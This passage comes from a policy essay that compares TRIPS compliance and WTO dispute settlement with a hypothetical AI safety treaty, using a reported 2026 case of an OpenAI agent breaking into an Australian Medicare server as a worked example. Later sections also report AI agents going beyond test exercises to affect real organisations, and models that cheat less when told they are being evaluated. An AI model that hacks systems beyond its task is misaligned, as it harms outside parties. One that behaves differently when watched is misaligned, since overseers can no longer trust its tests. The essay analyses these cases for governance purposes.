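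The way the review combined its studies adds another uncertainty. It converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. If two studies find the same effect but one has four times as much data, the larger study's standard error will be about half as large and its Z-statistic about twice as high. Trade and finance treaties might therefore stand out partly because governments keep better records of trade and payments than of torture.

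### Easy promises or honest mistakes?

A high compliance rate may also mean that a treaty required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that governments generally comply with regulatory treaties with little enforcement, but dispute that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They measure a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done anyway. A deeper treaty gives each government more to gain by cheating, so it needs a larger penalty to deter cheating. Governments that dislike penalties will write shallow treaties that everyone complies with.

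Downs and colleagues were responding to what they called the managerial school, whose best-known members are the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. This school holds that governments usually mean to keep their promises, and that when they fail, it is because the treaty is unclear, they lack money and trained staff, or large changes take time. Its members recommend clarifying the rules, sharing information and helping weak governments, since sanctions are expensive and governments rarely use them.

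TRIPS is a good test of the two theories because it required large legal changes in some countries and small ones in others. The United States had to change its patent law only a little, but India had to introduce patents on medicines. If governments complied only with easy duties, the countries with the most to change should have had the worst record. Yet India introduced these patents on time, while the United States was in breach twice, for long periods, over small changes to copyright and trademark law.

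This is consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument that deep treaties need enforcement to work. TRIPS had strong enforcement where it was deepest, because developing countries feared losing access to rich markets. It was also less deep than it looked, since India had a ten-year delay and could refuse patents on new forms of old drugs.

The managerial view explains other parts of the record better. The transition periods in TRIPS gave governments time to build patent offices, and the dispute over Chinese piracy thresholds was partly about an unclear phrase. But the United States kept its music exemption after a panel had explained exactly what was wrong with it, and Congress had the staff to fix it. Negotiators also often leave a term unclear on purpose because neither side would sign a clear version, and a government that later exploits the term does so deliberately.

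An AI treaty could easily produce the kind of high compliance that Downs and colleagues distrust. If it required only the tests that leading developers already ran voluntarily, compliance might be nearly perfect without making anyone safer. The treaty would begin to matter when a developer wanted to stop testing, or when a government had to impose a test that its companies opposed.

### Did patent laws converge?

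On paper, governments have largely complied with TRIPS. The WTO records that Abbott cites show that governments used to notify mainly their first laws under the treaty and now mostly notify amendments and replacements, as one would expect once nearly every member has the basic statutes.

Economists often measure the strength of patent laws with an index that Juan Carlos Ginarte and Walter Park developed in the 1990s. It scores each country from zero to five by adding up five parts: which inventions can be patented, how long protection lasts, what enforcement the law provides, how far the law restricts patent owners' rights, and which patent treaties the country has joined. Many developing countries' scores rose steeply in the decade after 1995. Rich countries already scored highly, so the gap narrowed.

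The index somewhat exaggerates the effect of TRIPS, because joining treaties by itself raises a country's score. It also measures what the law provides, so a country gets credit for injunctions even if its courts never grant them. A higher average also does not show that every country has reached the minimum standard.

India's timing in introducing drug patents is hard to explain without TRIPS. But the treaty was not the only cause of the change, since Brazil introduced them years before it had to.

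Studies of how developing countries put TRIPS into law have found much more variety than a single score can show. Carolyn Deere's *The Implementation Game* (2009) describes how French-speaking African countries, many of them among the poorest in the WTO, joined a regional agreement with stricter rules than TRIPS required of them. India and Brazil had more legal expertise and made more use of the treaty's leeway. This fits poorly with the managerial view, which would lead one to expect weak governments to fall short. Some of them passed stricter laws than they had to, partly because they lacked the expertise to find out how little was required, though they may not have had the staff to enforce those laws.

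### Standards without a working court

Abbott expects the TRIPS standards to outlast the WTO because they have become what he calls a "common law" of intellectual property, a set of shared expectations that few governments or businesses want to upset. Other trade agreements repeat the standards or build on them. Even the American deal with Malaysia, which has no neutral panel, takes its definition of intellectual property from TRIPS. Abbott thinks everyone now tolerates TRIPS, though it satisfies no one.

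His example of how such a system can work is the handling of disputes over internet domain names. Panellists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, decide whether somebody has registered a name in bad faith. They follow a shared body of past decisions, though they don't have to, and explain any departure. The comparison leaves out that the companies that register domain names have agreed by contract to carry out the panellists' decisions, so a loser cannot keep the name. No third party can carry out a ruling against a country by changing its patent law.

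No wave of patent repeals followed the loss of the WTO's appeals court, but this only partly supports Abbott. The United States can still use Section 301 against countries whose patent laws it dislikes, and many countries have promised strong patents in separate trade agreements, so enforcement has mostly moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Seven years is also a short time to expect repeals, because governments rarely rewrite these laws.

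Abbott's argument depends heavily on industry. Companies with valuable patents wanted TRIPS, and they now watch for breaches, sue in national courts and ask their governments for help abroad. Abbott expects countries to go on defending their companies' investments whatever happens to the WTO. More of those companies are now Chinese, so China, once mainly a target of complaints, has its own reasons to keep the standards. Industry support has limits, though. Between 2007 and 2011, a group of governments negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which went further than TRIPS. Critics called it overreach and fought its entry into force, and the agreement never took effect.

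AI safety rules would have fewer private defenders, because they impose costs on the companies they cover. A developer that already ran careful tests might want its rivals to pay for similar tests too, and insurers or large customers might insist on testing. Such support could help, but it would be much less reliable than a drug company's interest in its own patent.

Laws that governments rarely revise would also be less useful for AI. A twenty-year patent term means the same today as it did in 1995, but an AI testing rule left unchanged for ten years could be worthless even if every country still had it in law. Governments would therefore need to keep agreeing to raise or rewrite minimum AI safety standards.

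## An AI safety breach taken through a trade-style dispute

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The government did not find out until September. No treaty covered the incident, but one modelled on TRIPS would have let Australia bring a case against the United States. The breach and OpenAI's response are real, but the treaty, claim and dispute described here are hypothetical.

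### What happened

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an agent (an AI model that can act through software tools) was researching medical spending for an internal OpenAI task. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it found a way to run commands without an account or password on a server that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

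OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

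The damage was small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

### The hypothetical claim

Suppose that Australia and the United States had both joined an AI safety treaty with two duties. Each party must ensure that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, test their agents before letting them act on the open internet. It must also ensure that they promptly report serious cross-border incidents to the affected government. The treaty copies the main TRIPS clauses that give parties leeway, including the free choice of method and the security exception.

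The treaty binds governments and the agent was OpenAI's, so the break-in alone would not put the United States in breach. Australia would have to show that American law did not require the tests and reports, or that American authorities failed to enforce the law. If there were no such law, the case would resemble the one over India's mailbox, where the complainant could rely mostly on published texts. If there were a law, much would depend on whether "ensure" makes every late report a breach by the state, or only requires the state to make a reasonable effort to prevent late reports.

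The reporting claim looks stronger than the testing claim. OpenAI writes in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models reached the websites "during internal training and evaluation". A rule requiring tests before release would therefore not have stopped the agent, which might have been being tested at the time.

Government tests can go wrong in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. A treaty that required testing would need to specify how developers should isolate the models they test, or the tests could cause some of the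 incidents the treaty was meant to prevent.

Australia might add a third claim, based on the award against China over patent injunctions, that American inaction frustrated Australia's own system of protection. South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China's standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) objects that the arbitrators treated Article 1.1 as a source of duties by itself, although the EU had invoked it only together with the article on patent rights. Even on the arbitrators' broad reading, the Australian claim would be weak. The award concerned Chinese court orders that barred companies from suing abroad, and the United States had not ordered OpenAI to keep quiet.

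### What Australia could prove

Australia would have unusually good evidence on the reporting claim. In its email, OpenAI explained how the model got in and offered "supporting evidence". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). The company admitted in its blog post that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

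OpenAI volunteered nearly all of this information. If a treaty turned such admissions into evidence against a developer's home country, companies might disclose less. OpenAI also decided what to disclose. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI considered the incident at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare too minor to meet its disclosure criterion, because the access "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age describes the same episode as a failed attempt to obtain non-public data.

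Evidence on testing would be much harder to obtain, because only the developer has the records and the means to search them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much searching this can take. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. A foreign government could not have done this and would not have known which transcripts to request.

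### American defences

The leeway clauses would give the United States several arguments:

- It could argue that its existing laws on hacking and negligence already gave developers enough reason to test and report. Australia has taken a similar approach, since the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe* says that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. But a panel that followed the rulings against India and China would ask whether those laws actually required a report to the affected government.
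- It could argue that the report was prompt and the incident not serious. OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to give a full account. Australian leaders, who wanted to reassure the public, called the effects minor, and the United States would certainly quote them.
- If the treaty copied the Council of Europe's exclusion for research on unreleased systems, the United States could argue that an internal agent fell outside the treaty altogether. This might defeat both claims.
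- It could refuse to hand over test results that revealed how well a model can hack, by invoking its security interests. Australia has secrets of its own to protect. It published the recommendations of its review of the incident but not the full report, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested was for reasons of national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

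Australia would probably win its reporting claim if American law contained no reporting duty and the treaty covered internal models. It would probably lose its testing claim for lack of proof, which is why the United States lost its main piracy claim against China.

### A ruling in 2030

The EU's case over Chinese patent injunctions took 41 months from complaint to final award. JD Supra gives the dates on which the EU requested a panel and WTO members created it, and Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, gives the date of the panel's report. If Australia had complained on 1 October 2026 and its case had moved at the same speed, the stages would have fallen as follows:

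| Stage | Chinese injunction case | Months after complaint | Hypothetical Medicare case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 18 February 2022 | 0 | 1 October 2026 |
| Request for a panel | 7 December 2022 | 9½ | July 2027 |
| Panel created | 27 January 2023 | 11 | September 2027 |
| Panel report given to both sides | 21 February 2025 | 36 | October 2029 |
| Final award | 21 July 2025 | 41 | March 2030 |
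| Losing side withdraws the measure | 23 September 2025 | 43 | May 2030 |

This timetable is optimistic. China had agreed to arbitrate any appeal. Australia belongs to the same arrangement, according to the list in World Trade Scanner's *EU Partial Victory in Arbitrators Award in EU-China*, but the United States does not. Unless the AI treaty had its own appeals court, the United States could block the ruling in late 2029 by appealing. Withdrawing a court policy is also quicker than getting a law through Congress. With the WTO's guideline maximum of fifteen months to comply, the United States might not have a law until June 2031.

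By the time of the final award, nobody would be using the models it concerned. The UK institute reported on its test of Mythos 5 in August 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had published results for two successors, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. Even at one new version every three months, Anthropic would release thirteen more models before the award.

Australia got results much faster without a treaty. OpenAI apologised within a week of the prime minister's announcement and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It also accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting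 After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Legislation is due in 2027.

Australia had some leverage of its own because AI companies want to use its land and renewable energy for data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the incident brought closer scrutiny of data centre approvals. A poorer country with no data centres to approve might have received little more than an apology. Such countries would have the most to gain from a treaty but would also find a 41-month case hardest to afford.

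### How much would the breach be worth?

Suppose Australia won and the United States still did nothing. Under WTO rules, Australia could withdraw trade benefits equal to the trade it was losing each year because of the breach. Arbitrators would estimate that loss by comparing Australia's actual trade with what it would have been if the United States had complied.

If American law had required a report within fifteen days of discovery, Australia would have heard about the breach by 27 August instead of 10 September. Australian exports would have been the same either way, so the lost trade is zero. The cost of investigating and repairing the server does not count, because it is not trade and WTO remedies do not cover past losses.

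A more generous treaty could use a different measure. The figures below rest on invented assumptions, but they show how widely the possible penalties vary:

| Basis for the penalty | Assumption | Annual amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trade | Earlier notice would not have changed Australian exports | About zero |
| Clean-up costs | Four incidents a year, as OpenAI identified in 2026, at A$500,000 each | A$2 million |
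| Expected harm | A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing Australia A$50 billion | A$50 million |
| Size of the offender's economy | 0.01 per cent of US national income of roughly $30 trillion | US$3 billion |

The clean-up figure is similar to the €1.2 million a year that arbitrators set for the US music exemption, which Congress has ignored for over two decades. Expected harm is the most logical basis for a safety rule, because a serious accident may not have happened yet. But nobody can confidently calculate the probability of one. Arbitrators as cautious as those in the music case would be unlikely to accept a guess of 1 in 1,000. If they accepted 1 in 100,000, the penalty would fall to A$500,000.

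A penalty based on national income avoids this problem. It would be large enough for Congress to notice, but it would not depend on how serious the breach was. A government could have to pay billions for one late email, unless the treaty reserved the full amount for grave or repeated failures.

### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

A government can repair most failures to protect a patent by changing its law and, if the treaty provides for it, paying for lost sales. Services Australia could repair its server too. But if the agent had published patients' records, no ruling could have made them private again, and a model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would do harm that later compliance could not undo. A system that begins to act 41 months after a complaint is much better suited to lost royalties than to such harm.

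Safety also depends heavily on the least careful party, which is known as the weakest-link problem. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 5.9 per cent. If the nine careful developers all halve their risk, that chance falls only to 5.4 per cent. If only the careless one reduces its risk, to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1.9 per cent.

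An AI treaty might achieve little if the one country that broke it hosted the tenth developer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a country that complied alone could put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the risk. This gives governments a reason to wait for each other. The problem is less severe for harms that require a capable model, because a careless developer with a weak model may be unable to cause them.

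Inspectors would have few developers to visit, but for the same reason, a ruling on American law would in practice be a ruling on OpenAI and two or three rivals. The US government would be defending companies it considers strategic, and their lawyers would probably help write its submissions.

The tests may also be misleading, because models increasingly recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent with an added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic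 found in its own audit that awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models are close behind, so the difficulty would not be confined to one party. Monitoring models in use may not make up for unreliable tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. A government could therefore enforce every test the treaty required, win any dispute about it, and still approve a dangerous model. Patent examiners do not face this problem, because an invention works the same way whether or not anyone is examining it.

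### The same case under different rules

Drafters could change the treaty in five ways that would each have altered the Medicare case. Each change would reduce governments' sovereignty (control over domestic decisions), secrecy and willingness to join.

A tribunal could use interim measures to restrict a developer's activities within weeks, before ruling on the dispute. Australia might have asked in October 2026 for an order keeping OpenAI's internal agents off the live internet. OpenAI says it has already blocked live access in the research environments concerned, so the order would have turned a company's promise into a legal duty. The tribunal would sometimes stop harmless work by mistake. The treaty could limit that damage by requiring evidence of possible irreversible harm and letting each order lapse after, say, ninety days.

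Developer-level penalties, such as fines or suspended sales, would fall on OpenAI alone, much as the US mechanism for Mexican factories penalises a single workplace. Australia already plans similar penalties without a treaty. Its new regulator could penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. In a treaty, the developer's home government could also promise not to obstruct such penalties. That promise would matter most to countries whose markets are too small for a developer to fear losing.

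Inspection would help with the testing claim, which Australia could not otherwise prove. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check what a developer does with its AI chips:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power the chips use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
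- the work of national intelligence agencies

The three methods that rely on people could begin fairly soon, but a determined government might get around the technical ones until researchers have solved a long list of problems. The methods also focus on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They might confirm which model OpenAI trained and which tests it ran, but would be less useful for finding one bad run among billions. An employee who knew about the incident in August could have told inspectors with much less effort.

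*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments have accepted intrusive weapons inspections. Under the first START treaty on nuclear arms, American and Soviet inspectors could watch certain factories around the clock. But the treaty banning biological weapons has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union broke it in secret until defectors revealed its programme. The United States rejected a proposed method of checking compliance with that treaty, partly to protect companies' proprietary information. AI developers would raise the same objection about their models.

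If the burden of proof were reversed, Australia would only have to show that an American agent had broken into its server. The United States would then have to prove that OpenAI had tested the agent properly and reported on time. If the United States refused to produce the records, the tribunal could presume a breach. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation rules can treat a refusal to cooperate the same way. But if the treaty kept the TRIPS clause on security information, a government could refuse without penalty. Reversing the burden would then help little unless the government had to let cleared inspectors confirm the tests in private.

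Automatic loss of access would work like the certification proposal, in which other countries stop trading in AI with a country whose regulation falls short. In this case, one late report would have cut Australian hospitals and businesses off from the American models they used. Governments that expected this would press the tribunal not to find a breach. A threat to suspend only OpenAI, and only after it missed a deadline to correct the problem, would be more believable.

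| Changed rule | Cost in sovereignty | Cost in secrecy | Effect on willingness to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | High: outsiders can stop a company's work before a ruling | Low, if public evidence of risk is enough | Deters countries with leading developers unless orders are short and narrow |
| Developer-level penalties | Moderate: foreign governments penalise a domestic company, but only in their own markets | Low | Probably the smallest deterrent |
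| Inspection | High: outsiders enter sites that may also do military work | High: models and code are at risk | Depends on methods that are mostly unproven |
| Reversed burden of proof | Moderate: a government keeps its laws but must justify them | High: the defence requires internal records | Attracts countries without developers and deters those with them |
| Automatic loss of access | Very high: one ruling can close many markets | Low | Deters nearly everyone, including countries that depend on foreign models |

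These burdens would fall most heavily on the United States and China, whose participation matters most because of the weakest-link problem. They might be more willing to accept them if they were more afraid. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that governments agreed to nuclear inspections, which were unprecedented at the time, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. A late email about health statistics is unlikely to create such fear, but a serious accident could.

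Governments would also want the right to withdraw. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for a treaty that caps the computing power used in training, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Under the same rule in the hypothetical treaty, the United States could give notice on the day of Australia's complaint and leave on 1 February 2027, more than five months before Australia requested a panel. The treaty would therefore need to keep a departing party bound by cases that had already begun. Of the five changes, only interim measures would be certain to take effect before the party left.
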